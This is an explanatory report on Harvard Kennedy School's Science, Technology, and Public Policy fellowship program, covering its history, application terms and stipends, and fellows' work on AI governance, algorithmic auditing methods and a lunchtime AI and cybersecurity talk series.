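# The fellowship program of Harvard's Science, Technology, and Public Policy Program and its fellows

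## What the program is and where it sits in the Belfer Center

The Science, Technology, and Public Policy Program (STPP) is a research program at Harvard Kennedy School, the university's graduate school of government and public policy. STPP studies how governments use scientific knowledge and shape the development of technology. It appoints fellows, who usually spend about a year at the school on their own research project. STPP is part of the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, a research center with about twenty programs and projects. Several of these also study technology and appoint fellows, so a Belfer fellow who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) may have no connection with STPP.

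### The school, the center and the program

Harvard Kennedy School trains people for public service through master's degrees and short courses for working officials. In 2024 it counted 82,400 alumni, of whom 24,400 held degrees. The Belfer Center is the school's oldest research center. According to the center's *Our History*, the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty saw in the early 1970s that universities offered no courses in arms control, and his Program for Science and International Affairs opened in 1973 to fill the gap. The program became the Belfer Center in 1997, named after the donors Robert and Renée Belfer.

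Doty came to policy through nuclear weapons, while STPP's founder, the physicist Harvey Brooks, was drawn by the broader question of what scientists and governments owe each other. *Harvey Brooks*, a memoir by his successor at STPP (Branscomb, 2014), describes a distinction that Brooks made famous. "Science for policy" is the use of scientific advice in public decisions, such as where to build a nuclear plant. "Policy for science" is deciding what research a government should pay for. Brooks observed that presidents mostly care about the advice and scientists mostly care about the funding.

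According to the Belfer Center's *Our Mission & History*, STPP's mission is to study how science and technology influence public policy, how policy influences science and technology, how the results affect human well-being, and how to make the process work better. The examples given range from climate change and renewable energy to broadband and cybersecurity. Hardly any technology falls outside this stated scope, but the program's recent work is much narrower.

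### Who counts as a fellow

Belfer programs appoint research fellows at three career stages. Predoctoral fellows are doctoral students who come for a year, usually to write their dissertations. Postdoctoral fellows finished their doctorates within the past few years. Mid-career fellows are experienced practitioners from government, business or civil society.

Other Belfer Center programs have appointed both academics and practitioners as fellows. The center's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) lists Apekshya Prasai, then a doctoral student in political science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as a research fellow in the International Security Program. Her dissertation examined how rebel groups organize violence along gendered lines. Renanah Miles Joyce deferred one semester of a postdoctoral fellowship to start a tenure-track job at Brandeis University and planned to return to finish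 the fellowship. Doug Calidas, chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, led a study group on the new federal semiconductor law as a fellow of the Technology and Public Purpose Project (TAPP) (Belfer Center, 2022).

On the Belfer Center's *Experts* page for the program, STPP encourages "early career researchers" to apply, which in practice means predoctoral and postdoctoral candidates.

The title "fellow" also covers people in quite different positions. Senior fellows are mostly former high officials and executives. Belfer Young Leaders are master's students who receive tuition money and work with a faculty mentor. National Security Fellows are military and intelligence officers on a ten-month course that the US Department of Defense accepts as equivalent to a senior war college. STPP research fellowships are separate from all three, though the center's totals often combine some of these groups.

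### From Brooks to Holdren and Schrag

Harvard established STPP in 1976, and Brooks directed it until he retired in 1986. The founding year comes from *Harvey Brooks* (2004), the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's obituary of Brooks, a longtime trustee. It is consistent with SNAC's archival biography, *Brooks, Harvey*, in which he became the first Benjamin Peirce Professor of Technology and Public Policy that same year.

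The program's origins go back to 1958, when Don Price, head of the school of public administration that later became the Kennedy School, invited Brooks into a Harvard seminar on science and public policy. Ten years later IBM gave Harvard $10 million because IBM's chief, Thomas Watson Jr., worried about public fears that computers would put people out of work. Economists on the project it funded soon concluded that computers would create at least as many jobs as they displaced, and Brooks used the money for a wider study of technology and society. The remaining money endowed the Peirce chair, as Branscomb tells the story.

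Lewis Branscomb took over STPP in 1986. Brooks and Graham Allison, a later director of the Belfer Center, recruited him after he had spent 14 years as IBM's chief scientist, according to Montgomery's student newspaper obituary, *Harvard Kennedy School Professor Emeritus Lewis Branscomb, ‘A Giant Among Giants,’ Dies*. He stayed until July 1996, according to Sigma Xi's *Lewis M. Branscomb*. His successor, John Holdren, told Montgomery that Branscomb had made information technology prominent in the program's work, which examined how calculators, mobile phones and laptops had reached the wider public and what harm they might bring. Branscomb also persuaded IBM to endow the program, and Holdren said every director since had benefited from the income.

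STPP's account of its history omits this decade. The Belfer Center's *Science, Technology, and Public Policy* page goes straight from the founding by Brooks to "the initial leadership of John Holdren". That is a mistake, or at best a very careless compression. The center's earlier tribute, *Harvey Brooks Professorship Created By Sidney Harman*, calls Branscomb "Brooks' successor as Director of STPP", and the program's 2012 staff list, the Belfer Center's *People*, lists him as director emeritus. The program's page also puts its tradition at "nearly four decades", but fifty years have passed since 1976, so parts of the text are probably old. The omission is unfortunate for anyone interested in technology governance, because Branscomb made computing a central subject.

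Holdren led STPP from 1996 until he left to become President Obama's science adviser. Venkatesh Narayanamurti, a physicist and former dean of engineering at Harvard, was director in 2012 while Holdren was on leave in Washington. By January 2016 Daniel Schrag was sole director, a period the program's short history leaves out. Holdren returned in 2017, and he and Schrag have directed STPP together since then. The program's page lists both as "Co-Chair" but uses "our Co-Director" for Schrag in a notice for an October reading group on renewable energy. The 2026 staff page also lists them as co-directors, and there is no sign that the two titles refer to different jobs.

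### How technology work spread across the center

For a while STPP seemed the natural place for cybersecurity work at Harvard Kennedy School. While directing the program, Narayanamurti was also a principal investigator of a research project called Explorations in Cyber International Relations. In January 2016 the Belfer family gave $15 million, partly to start a Cyber Security Project. The Belfer Center made the project part of a wider Cyber Initiative, which Schrag led as head of STPP. When the center introduced the project's director, the former Pentagon official Michael Sulmeyer, it said the new project "sits" in STPP.

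The arrangement did not last. In 2019 Lauren Zabierek, newly graduated from the Kennedy School, became director of what was now simply the Cyber Project. The Belfer Center announced her appointment alongside new heads for two sister projects, one on defending elections and one on Chinese cyber policy. Eric Rosenbach, a former Pentagon cyber official and then the center's co-director, became the project's principal investigator. The project had its own non-resident fellows. In 2021 Chris Krebs, former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, became a joint senior fellow of the Cyber Project and the Homeland Security Project (Belfer Center, 2021). STPP had no part in that appointment. By 2022 the center named only two projects as joint undertakings of STPP, the Arctic Initiative and the nuclear-policy project Managing the Atom.

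TAPP began separately from STPP. Ash Carter, the former US secretary of defense who directed the Belfer Center, founded it in 2018 to make new technologies serve the public good, and he led it until his death in October 2022. Its fellows were practitioners. In 2022, four worked in residence, on subjects such as the governance of blockchain platforms and home solar power, and nine more took part while keeping their regular jobs. After Carter died, Narayanamurti, by then STPP's director emeritus, helped Rosenbach run TAPP for a time. The center's annual reports show no closer link between TAPP and STPP. TAPP closed in the summer of 2023.

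That same summer Rosenbach founded the Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy Program (DETS). It took over the subjects of an older Defense Project and added new ones; the Belfer Center's *Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy* page lists space, AI, autonomous systems, digital currencies and synthetic biology. Zabierek had left the Cyber Project for a government post early in 2023. In that year's report, the center announced a closing date for TAPP but not for the Cyber Project, but by 2025 it was crediting new cybersecurity research to DETS.

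The newest addition is the Program on Emerging Technology, Scientific Advancement, and Global Policy (ETSAGP), which the Belfer Center (2024) launched in September 2024 under Michael McQuade, a former head of research at Carnegie Mellon University. It has covered AI from the start, along with quantum computing and biotechnology. Mao and Patel's *Harvard Kennedy School Belfer Center Launches New Program On Technology* described it as new dean Jeremy Weinstein's first major step towards more work on technology at the school. ETSAGP appointed six predoctoral and postdoctoral fellows for its first year, including Anka Reuel, who came to study the responsible development and use of AI, and Anatoly Levshin, who came to study AI in diplomatic and security decisions. Carter's widow, Stephanie Carter, said at the launch that the program would "pick up the thread" of his last years, which makes ETSAGP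 an informal successor to TAPP. ETSAGP has since sought mid-career people as well, and the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology, Scientific Advancement, and Global Policy* page invites senior innovators from the private sector to become "Nova Fellows".

Of these four bodies, only the Cyber Project has a documented institutional tie to STPP, and only in its early years. A person could still hold appointments in two places, so the program that granted each fellowship has to be determined case by case.

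By 2025 the division of subjects was fairly clear. ETSAGP worked on AI, biosecurity, energy and supply chains, and its second group of fellows studied topics such as digital sovereignty and the geopolitics of small AI systems. DETS worked on military technology. That fall Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy secretary of defense, Aditi Kumar, formerly of the Pentagon's innovation unit, and the software executive Thomas Kenney joined DETS as senior fellows (Belfer Center, 2025). STPP appeared in the center's yearly review for its work on climate finance with the Environment and Natural Resources Program (ENRP). ENRP, ETSAGP and Harvard's engineering school took on a new study of how data centers affect the electricity grid, although the topic overlapped with STPP's main subject.

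STPP kept some of its work on AI, including oversight of a Council for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in 2022 and 2023. But other parts of the Belfer Center are now more obvious choices for a researcher who wants a fellowship on AI.

### Joint appointments with ENRP

ENRP is the Kennedy School's center for research on energy, climate and natural resources, and it shares much of its energy work with STPP. The two have also shared staff. In 2023, Amanda Sardonis was associate director of both, and one communications specialist worked for both. The Belfer Center listed them as a single research team when it announced its new fellows for 2023–24.

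Some fellows belong to both STPP and ENRP, and they are as much STPP fellows as those whom STPP appointed alone. In 2022 Schrag, for STPP, and Henry Lee, ENRP's director, supervised four "STPP-ENRP fellows" who studied obstacles to low-carbon energy in China. Holdren joined them as a supervisor the next year. The fellows' work was part of a larger collaboration with Tsinghua University in Beijing, in which teams on both sides tried to identify technologies and policies that could decarbonize the two countries' energy systems by mid-century.

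Such arrangements are common at the center. Managing the Atom is a joint project of STPP, ENRP and the International Security Program, and all of its new fellows in 2023–24 also held appointments with other Belfer teams. Joint appointments help researchers whose work falls between fields, but they make it hard to count exactly how many fellows any one program has.

### How many fellows there are

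The large numbers all describe the Belfer Center as a whole and don't show how many fellows STPP has had. In 2023, its anniversary year, the center said it had been home to nearly 1,400 fellows in half a century. Elsewhere that year it wrote of more than 1,700 former fellows and staff, a wider group.

Annual figures also need care because the categories changed from year to year. For 2022 the center reported close to 250 fellows, a total that included master's students and professional programs; the same report listed more than 150 research fellows. In 2023–24, 67 new fellows, seven of them senior fellows, joined more than 120 already there. For 2025–26 the center announced more than fifty new fellows and visiting scholars. For 2026–27 the Belfer Center (2026) reported more than fifty research fellows and visiting scholars. The drop from 67 may therefore be smaller or larger than it looks.

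The announcements give no total number of STPP fellows. The closest figure is for 2022, when there were four STPP-ENRP fellows on China. STPP's work on India also brought what the center called a "major expansion" of resident Indian postdoctoral fellows that year, but the announcements give no number for them. The total for 2022 was therefore certainly higher than four.

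## How fellows are chosen and what the appointment provides

STPP recruits through the Belfer Center's yearly fellowship round, which it shares with several other programs. The call titled "Energy, Climate, and Technology Policy" covers fellowships at both STPP and ENRP, and is open to doctoral students, recent doctoral graduates, visiting scholars and junior faculty.

### The application for 2027–28

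Applications for the 2027–28 academic year were open from October 1 to December 1, 2026, and recommendation letters are due December 15, according to the Belfer Center's *Fellowships* page. The call lists no decision date for STPP applicants. In the previous round, the center promised decisions by the end of February, according to the copy of its call in Fundit's *Belfer Center Fellowships*, so February 2027 is a reasonable guess.

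Applicants must send a CV, a research statement, a writing sample and contact details for three recommenders, according to the Belfer Center's *Energy, Climate, and Technology Policy* page. In the research statement, which runs to three to five pages, they must state their research question, explain why it matters to policymakers now, list the papers or talks they plan to produce, and set out a project plan with the resources they need and a rough timetable.

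The center doesn't explain how reviewers use each element, but most of it is easy to infer. Reviewers can judge from the question whether anyone at the program could supervise the work, and from the plan whether the applicant can finish it in ten months. The policy element probably matters more than a doctoral student would expect, because a good dissertation topic can be of no use to anyone in government. Managing the Atom, the joint nuclear-policy project, explicitly requires applicants to identify the audience for their research and the problem it would help that audience address, according to the Belfer Center's *Managing the Atom Fellowship* page. STPP applicants would do well to include the same information.

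The writing sample must be in English, under 50 pages and written by the applicant alone. It can be unpublished, such as a dissertation chapter or white paper. Its stated purpose is to show how well the applicant writes in English, and reviewers couldn't tell who had written a co-authored paper. The ban on co-authors is harder on applicants in some fields than others. An atmospheric scientist, for example, may have published only with co-authors and would then have to send a thesis chapter or write something new.

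The letters give reviewers outside evidence about the applicant, such as how close a doctoral student is to finishing. STPP doesn't ask doctoral students for a transcript, though Managing the Atom and the International Security Program do.

### Who makes the choice

The Belfer Center's "major research teams" select the fellows, according to its *Fellowship Types* page. A team can be small; the one that worked on China in 2022 had two supervisors and four fellows. New fellows are supposed to contribute to projects already under way, so even an excellent proposal probably has little chance if no team is studying its subject.

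In the 2024–25 round, applicants could submit one application to more than one program, according to Fundit's copy of that year's general call. The center expected them to have academic or professional experience in the area they applied for.

There seem to be no published figures for how many people apply to STPP or what share it accepts, and no published scoring scheme or list of application reviewers. The Belfer Center's *Fellows Enrich Center Through Research and Diversity of Perspectives* (2017) describes the center's fellowship program as "known for its selectivity" but gives no acceptance rate.

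Unlike the Belfer Center, the Harvard Academy publishes application and acceptance numbers for every year since 2007. It received 522 completed applications in fall 2025 and selected five people, just under 1 percent, according to its page *Do you have any application and acceptance statistics from previous years?* That rate is a poor guide to the odds at STPP, because the Academy offers longer appointments (four funded terms at the university) and very few of them. But the Belfer Center could publish a similar table. Without one, an STPP applicant can't tell whether the odds are one in five or one in a hundred.

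### Stipend, health cover and other terms

An STPP fellowship lasts one ten-month academic year. Fellows receive a stipend, office space and some support for research expenses, including travel. Most fellows move to the Boston area for the appointment, according to the Belfer Center's *The Fellowship Experience* page, and they can use Harvard's libraries and other facilities. The general call for 2024–25 mentioned possible renewal, but STPP's current call does not.

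STPP doesn't publish the amount of its stipend, but the web pages for three other Belfer Center fellowships list theirs: Managing the Atom, the *International Security Program Fellowship* and the *Technology and Geopolitics Fellowship*.

| Fellowship | Academic year | Predoctoral stipend | Postdoctoral stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing the Atom | 2026–27 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| International Security Program | 2027–28 | $55,000 | $65,000 |
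| Technology and Geopolitics (ETSAGP) | 2026–27 | up to about $70,000 | up to about $80,000 |
| Energy, Climate, and Technology Policy (STPP and ENRP) | 2027–28 | not published | not published |

An STPP stipend probably falls within these ranges. Managing the Atom may be the best comparison because STPP is one of its parent programs, but nothing in the call confirms it.

Health coverage depends on career stage. Postdoctoral fellows qualify for Harvard's staff benefits, including health insurance. Doctoral students, and anyone whose doctorate is more than five years old, "may receive" reimbursement for some or all of their insurance premiums. The International Security Program makes a firmer promise to the same two groups, who "will receive" full or partial reimbursement. The difference could be worth thousands of dollars, so a doctoral student with an offer from STPP may want to ask about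 it before accepting.

All applicants must state whether they want full or partial funding and name other possible sources. STPP gives no reason for this, but the International Security Program explains that it has only a limited number of funded places. A program can appoint more people when some fellows bring a grant or a sabbatical salary. Managing the Atom and the International Security Program also offer appointments without a stipend. STPP's call mentions neither such appointments nor whether outside money improves an applicant's chances.

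In return, STPP expects fellows to work with each other and with its faculty and staff. In the 2024–25 general call, the center expected predoctoral fellows to work on their dissertations and ideally finish them, and postdoctoral fellows to complete a book, monograph or other significant publication. It expected faculty and professional fellows to complete a substantial research project or a series of papers.

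### The research areas and the programs behind them

The current call lists five research areas, three of them assigned to STPP. One is decarbonization in the United States and China, which continues the program's earlier work on China. STPP is looking for research on where the two countries could cooperate and how policy could bring new clean technologies into wide use. Suggested topics include coordinating climate policy between American states and Chinese provinces, and transferring battery technology from East Asian companies to American carmakers.

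STPP also wants fellows to study the governance of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space. Proposals could examine what happens if one country acts alone, who would be liable for regional side effects, or the danger of rapid warming if a deployment suddenly stopped. Candidates need experience in the subject or a relevant skill, such as climate modeling or international law.

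STPP's remaining area is climate resilience in the Asia-Pacific region, with a focus on "Super El Niño" events, which are unusually strong warmings of the tropical Pacific that disrupt weather far away. Fellows would combine physical forecasts of droughts, fires and floods with studies of their social and economic effects, and turn the results into plans that local governments can use.

ENRP is seeking one fellow for its Project on Grid Integration through the "AI and Data Center Fellowship." The fellow will study how data centers affect the American electric grid, land, water, and nearby communities, and how regulation or technology could make the grid more reliable and fair. The fellowship does not cover the governance of AI systems, although its title might suggest otherwise.

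The call doesn't identify the program responsible for the climate finance fellowship, which is part of a "Climate Finance Research Initiative", but the evidence points mainly to ENRP. The initiative aims to "disentangle" a project's climate benefits from its development benefits so that global investors can pay for the climate part. *The Green Swap* (Deep, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an ENRP paper, pursues the same idea in nearly the same words, and Lee is ENRP's director. The paper proposes a financial instrument in which developers in poorer countries give up carbon credits, an arrangement meant to lower the cost of financing renewable energy (Harvard Magazine, *Greening Global Finance*, 2025).

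The team included people from the Kennedy School's Center for International Development as well as ENRP, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Development-Optimal Climate Finance* (2025). In its 2025 review, the Belfer Center credited both STPP and ENRP with climate finance work. Most likely, ENRP leads and STPP takes part, so a fellow in this area could hold an appointment with either program or both.

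Technology researchers used to have more fellowships to choose from. For 2022–23 the Belfer Center (2021) advertised thirteen, including one in cybersecurity, one in "Technological Systems and Innovation Policy" and one at TAPP. None of these three was on the center's list for 2026–27.

### Where a doctoral student of AI regulation would apply

A doctoral student in political science who wants to compare how the United States, the European Union and China regulate AI would find no suitable place at STPP. The introduction to the call mentions AI only for its role in "next generation energy systems".

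The Technology and Geopolitics Fellowship, which ETSAGP runs, is the better choice. Its suggested topics include international cooperation and national competition in regulating technology, and the effects of emerging technologies on governance and democracy. Applicants must be enrolled in a doctoral program, pass their general examinations before the appointment starts, and have made significant progress on the dissertation. The calendar is the same as STPP's, and the materials are nearly the same, with a transcript added. ETSAGP publishes its maximum stipend, but its predoctoral fellows are not eligible for benefits.

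A purely domestic study, such as one on how American states regulate AI in hiring, fits ETSAGP less well because the program asks for research where technology and geopolitics meet. Harvard Kennedy School's fellowship guide lists an alternative outside the Belfer Center, the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, which includes technology and democracy among its themes and takes doctoral students as research fellows. ENRP's data center place is the obvious choice for a student interested mainly in how regulators should handle AI companies' electricity demand.

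### Where an experienced technologist would apply

STPP's current call has no mid-career track, so an engineer with twenty years in industry and no doctorate would struggle to qualify. The center's page on fellowship types lists only two professional-track programs, the National Security Fellowship and the Recanati-Kaplan Foundation Fellowship for intelligence officers. Government agencies choose the fellows for both, so a private-sector engineer can't apply directly.

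ETSAGP's Nova Fellowship is meant for such a person. When the Belfer Center (2026) announced it in April 2026, the center's director, Meghan O'Sullivan, said it needs voices from the private sector because that sector now drives the development of transformative technologies. According to the Belfer Center's *Nova Fellowship* page, fellows work part-time for three to ten months and spend at least 30 percent of that period in Cambridge, or about four weeks for the shortest term and three months for the longest. Each fellow must produce at least one substantial piece of work, such as a policy paper or a workshop, and spend time with students.

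The Nova application requires much less material than STPP's. Candidates send a CV, two statements of up to 500 words each, a short description of their schedule and two professional references, and they can apply at any time of year. ETSAGP's published selection criteria are the merit of the proposal, its potential impact, and the candidate's commitment to the global policy debate. Fellows get a workstation, a student research assistant and possibly some travel money. The terms include no stipend, so fellows will probably need other income. Those who stay employed by a technology company must comply with Harvard's conflict-of-interest rules.

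STPP has taken practitioners in the past, including the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. It has sought at least some practitioners by open call. For 2023–24, STPP and ENRP jointly advertised a fellowship on agriculture and energy that was open to "mid-career professionals from the public and private sectors" (Lee, *Accepting Applications*).

People can also join the center by invitation. In July 2025 its executive director, Colbert (2025), invited the former Pentagon official Mick Mulroy to become a senior fellow, and he joined the Intelligence Project. STPP may have made appointments this way too, but the center's announcements for 2025–26 and 2026–27 don't list any new senior fellow as belonging to STPP.

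Practitioners may still have two options. The Arctic Initiative, a joint project of STPP and ENRP, has its own fellowship, which was open to "seasoned practitioners" in the 2026–27 round. The climate finance place also suits a practitioner better than most academics, despite the wording at the top of the call, because its ideal candidate has designed and carried out financial transactions as a lawyer, financier or investment banker. A banker without a doctorate may want to ask the program about eligibility before writing a research statement.

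## What fellows produced on AI, cybersecurity and technology governance

STPP's recent work on AI began with the Council on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence, a group of outside experts that the Belfer Center and Bank of America announced in April 2018. The bank agreed to fund the council's first three years. Agrawal reported in *Kennedy School and Bank of America Create Council On Artificial Intelligence* that Schrag, STPP's co-director, wanted the council to "figure out the rules of the road" for AI. He thought earlier groups had drawn mostly on the technology industry and left out the service companies and manufacturers that also used AI.

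Thirty leaders from government, business, universities and civil society came to the first meeting that November. They discussed a case study on hiring with machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in past data. The Belfer Center reported that participants accepted that the competitive advantage might be too great for companies to pass up, but saw a risk that rapid adoption would erode public confidence.

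Schrag concluded that the public demand for transparency "may be misplaced" and that "the real issue is human accountability." A rejected job applicant would gain little from seeing the software's formula, but could gain a lot if a particular person had to answer for the decision. David Eaves, a council member who ran the Kennedy School's digital program, took the milder position that transparency is one way to provide accountability, and that other ways are sometimes fairer or more effective. Schrag's argument seems half right, because few people could learn much from a model's inner workings, but nobody can hold a company to account without some evidence of how its decisions turn out.

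Bank of America funded the council and had an interest in the rules its members might favor, because banks use algorithms to decide who gets credit. An argument against transparency also suits any company that wants to keep its models private. Cathy Bessant, the bank's chief operations and technology officer, was a council member. The center's stated safeguard was that Kennedy School faculty, researchers and staff set the research agenda and ran the council. That protects the choice of topics from the bank's influence better than it protects the discussions. The center's press release gives no sign that the bank influenced Schrag's view, but a press release would be unlikely to mention such influence.

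In the winter of 2021–22, when the bank's first three years should have been over, the council took on Cathy O'Neil as a partner and fellow, according to the Belfer Center. Her appointment was with STPP.

### Three kinds of audit

O'Neil has a Harvard doctorate in mathematics and worked at a hedge fund before becoming a data scientist. In 2016 she published *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a best-selling book about the harm caused by secret and unaccountable scoring systems. That year she also founded ORCAA, an algorithmic auditing firm. An algorithmic audit is a structured test of whether an automated decision system harms or unfairly treats the people it affects.

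At an STPP seminar, O'Neil divided audits into adversarial, invitational and regulatory types. The Belfer Center's *AI Cyber Lunch* announcement linked adversarial audits to law enforcement investigations, invitational audits to companies' checks on their own values and compliance, and regulatory audits to how regulators make and enforce rules. STPP did not record the session, but cases from O'Neil's field show how each type of audit can work.

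An adversarial audit starts when an investigator suspects wrongdoing. Before founding ORCAA, O'Neil worked for the Illinois attorney general on a case against a payday lender that forced borrowers to buy insurance. The lender's employees testified that they had forgotten how the business ran, but O'Neil had all its data and could work out how it ran from that. Illinois capped interest at about 36 percent a year, and she calculated that the insurance pushed the real rate above 500 percent. The lender settled, and O'Neil helped calculate how much it owed its customers, as she recalled in SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*.

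An enforcement case can also lead to years of supervision. The US Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements that reached some groups more than others. Under the settlement, Meta must compare the people eligible to see an advertisement with those who see it, and keep the difference within limits that tighten over time. An independent monitor checks the results, according to *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides for a California Assembly committee.

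In an invitational audit, a company hires the auditor and supplies the data, which can come from live use or from a test. ORCAA first asks for whom the system could fail. It interviews the people affected, lists their concerns in a table called an Ethical Matrix, and measures the most serious ones. The client then gets a report with recommendations. Some laws, including a New York City law on automated hiring tools, require such audits, but otherwise a client is mostly free to ignore the findings. O'Neil said her private clients usually come because they fear regulators or lawsuits, and that these clients disappeared after Donald Trump's reelection. If so, companies commission invitational audits largely because they fear the other two kinds.

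In a regulatory audit, the regulator can demand the same records from every insurer, apply one test to them all and see which ones lag behind. In April 2022 Colorado's insurance regulator engaged O'Neil's firm to help implement a law restricting insurers' use of consumer data, according to the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Division of Insurance Partners with ORCAA to Protect Colorado Insurance Consumers* (2022). Under the state's draft rules, a statistically significant gap of more than five percentage points in approval rates led to further tests. If those tests traced the gap to unconventional data, such as risk scores bought from outside vendors, the insurer had to act immediately to correct it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*.

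### How Explainable Fairness works

O'Neil's method for measuring such gaps is called Explainable Fairness. *Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing* (O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel, 2024, *West Virginia Law Review*) describes it in detail.

The method is the work of an STPP fellow, but it would be a stretch to call it a product of the fellowship, because the link is mainly one of timing. O'Neil was already presenting the method in April 2022, a few months after her fellowship began, but she described it as ORCAA's work. She did so again in *Dealing with High Impact AI* (2023), her statement for a US Senate forum. Holli Sargeant had a separate connection to Harvard as a visiting researcher at the law school during her Cambridge doctorate, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

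The basic rule is that no group should fare better than another on average unless a valid reason explains the difference. In an invented example, a lender has 2,000 student borrowers, half in racial group A and half in group B. The auditor and the regulator choose an outcome to examine, such as the interest rate. If the lender doesn't record race, the auditor estimates it from names and addresses, with some errors. The auditor then compares the two groups' average interest rates.

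| Credit score | Borrowers in A | Average rate in A | Borrowers in B | Average rate in B | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 6.0% | 400 | 6.3% | 0.3 |
| Low | 200 | 10.0% | 600 | 10.3% | 0.3 |
| All borrowers | 1,000 | 6.8% | 1,000 | 8.7% | 1.9 |

Group B pays 1.9 points more. If the regulator tolerates a gap of up to one point, the lender has to justify the difference, and it cites credit scores. If the regulator accepts this reason, the auditor compares borrowers with similar scores, finds a gap of 0.3 points, and the lender passes. Otherwise, the gap remains 1.9 points and the lender fails. The loans are the same in both cases, and no statistical test can determine which verdict is right.

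With several factors, the auditor uses regression, a technique that estimates the effect of one variable while holding others constant. For this lender the equation is:

rate = c + b₁ × group + b₂ × credit score + error

The key number is b₁, which measures the gap. It is 1.9 when the auditor leaves out credit scores and 0.3 when the auditor accounts for them.

The regulator also needs a way to decide which reasons are legitimate. O'Neil's slides, *Explainable Fairness* (2022), propose a balancing test for car insurance that would work for loans too. The auditor divides the r² for how well a factor predicts the outcome by the r² for how well race predicts the factor. An r² is the share of the variation in one variable that another explains. In the invented data, race explains about 17 percent of the variation in credit scores. If credit scores explain 50 percent of the variation in interest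 rates, the ratio is about 3. The regulator would accept credit scores if it required a ratio of 2, but not if it required 4. O'Neil left the threshold blank, as well as two proposed caps, one on how closely a single factor may track race and another on how well all the accepted factors together may predict it.

The choice of outcome matters just as much. For car insurance, O'Neil proposed the loss ratio, or claims divided by premiums. Suppose drivers in group A pay $1,000 a year and cost the insurer $700 in claims, while those in group B pay $1,300 and cost $910. Both ratios are 70 percent, so group B's higher premiums match its higher claims. If group B costs only $780, its ratio falls to 60 percent, and the insurer has to explain where the extra money goes. O'Neil thought an insurer's expenses might legitimately differ between groups but its profits probably could not.

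In 2022, the authors had not settled whether insurers should be allowed to count the value of the car. Jacob Appel wrote in a comment on the slides that insurers would probably insist on it and that regulators might have to allow it even if it tracked race closely, "but we need to figure this out."

A more basic problem is that a factor can reflect past discrimination and still pass as legitimate. In the loan example, 60 percent of group B have low credit scores, against 20 percent of group A. Once the regulator accepts credit scores, the audit no longer covers the reasons for that difference. O'Neil is aware of this problem, and at a 2026 meeting of actuaries she discussed whether credit scores and geography stand in for redlining, the old practice of marking minority neighborhoods as places to avoid lending or insuring. She also described a premium gap between racial groups of drivers that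 often persisted after accounting for age, gender and type of vehicle, according to *Navigating Risk and Fairness in P&C Insurance with Algorithmic Auditing* (Nibbelin, 2026).

O'Neil would have the company and the regulator argue over each factor in turn. This at least lets the public see which reasons the regulator accepted. But it needs a regulator willing to reject factors, because a weak one could approve enough of them to make the gap disappear.

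The method also shows that Schrag was partly right, because an auditor can test a lender's results without seeing the model that produced them. But the auditor needs the lender's records, so accountability still requires considerable disclosure.

### What audits cannot show

O'Neil has become open about the limits of auditing. In the July 2026 SuperDataScience interview, she said most of the harm algorithms do is statistical. With enough data, an auditor can show that a hiring system is biased against women, but showing that it kept a particular woman from getting a job is much harder, because the employer may have had a valid reason to pass her over. Compensation therefore usually goes to everyone the system could have harmed.

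A good audit result doesn't prove that a system is safe. O'Neil said some of her competitors will write whatever a client wants to hear for a low fee. Audits can create a false sense of security, and no checklist can replace knowledge of how a company uses its system, according to Frazier and O'Neil (2026) on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law. O'Neil wants auditors to publish their methods and code even when the results stay private.

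Publishing the code would also help because reasonable analysts can reach different answers from the same data. O'Neil told the actuaries about a 1973 dispute over graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted men at a higher rate overall, but rates within departments were roughly equal, and women had tended to apply to the more competitive departments. With the code, an outsider could rerun an audit under different assumptions and see whether the conclusion still holds.

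Companies can also game any single measure. O'Neil saw this in finance, where banks relied on "value at risk", an estimate of the losses they would exceed only on rare bad days. Traders could hide danger in those days because the estimate did not describe them. She recommends that companies monitor a "cockpit" of several measures, each with a warning level, for as long as the system is running. This is sensible, but it costs more than a yearly test, and the company still has to choose which measures to include.

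### The AI Cyber Lunch

In fall 2022, O'Neil and the security expert Bruce Schneier revived the Belfer Center's lunchtime cybersecurity talks after the pandemic and made AI and algorithms their explicit theme for the first time. STPP hosted the series, but Schneier was a fellow of the Cyber Project, according to the center's *Series Explores AI and Algorithm Regulations and Practices* (2022). The talks took place every Wednesday and also covered internet security and digital rights, according to the center's *AI Cyber Lunch Series* page.

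Some speakers disagreed with the premise of O'Neil's work. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, wanted governments to ban certain uses of AI, including software that claims to recognize emotions. She said no amount of oversight could make them acceptable. An audit tests whether a system treats people equally, and emotion recognition could pass while intruding on everyone equally. Cindy Cohn, who led the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that privacy needs systemic solutions because individuals can't protect it alone.

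Other talks dealt with the economics of security. Josephine Wolff of Tufts University described the history of insurance against cyberattacks and its exclusions for acts of war. Ryan Ellis of Northeastern University criticized "bug bounties", which companies pay to outsiders who find flaws in their software. Ellis argued that these outsiders bear the risk, since a company pays only if it judges the flaw valid.

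Schneier gave a talk based on his essay "The Coming AI Hackers". He defines a hack as something that follows a system's rules but defeats their purpose. By that definition, people can hack any set of rules. A tax loophole is a vulnerability in the tax code, and a tax avoidance scheme is the exploit. Financial markets and elections have similar weaknesses.

AI systems already find flaws in computer code and loopholes in contracts, he argues. If they start to find similar weaknesses in laws and markets, they will do so at computer speed, and people will be able to exploit them on a huge scale. Governments repair their rules at human speed, which "won't nearly be enough", according to the Belfer Center's *AI Cyber Lunch* summary of the talk.

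The argument is strongest where a machine applies the rules automatically, as in software or electronic trading. It is weaker for tax law, because a judge can reject a scheme that follows the letter of the law but clearly defeats its purpose. But courts are slow, and thousands of new schemes arriving at once could overwhelm them, so Schneier's worry about how quickly the rules can be repaired still holds.

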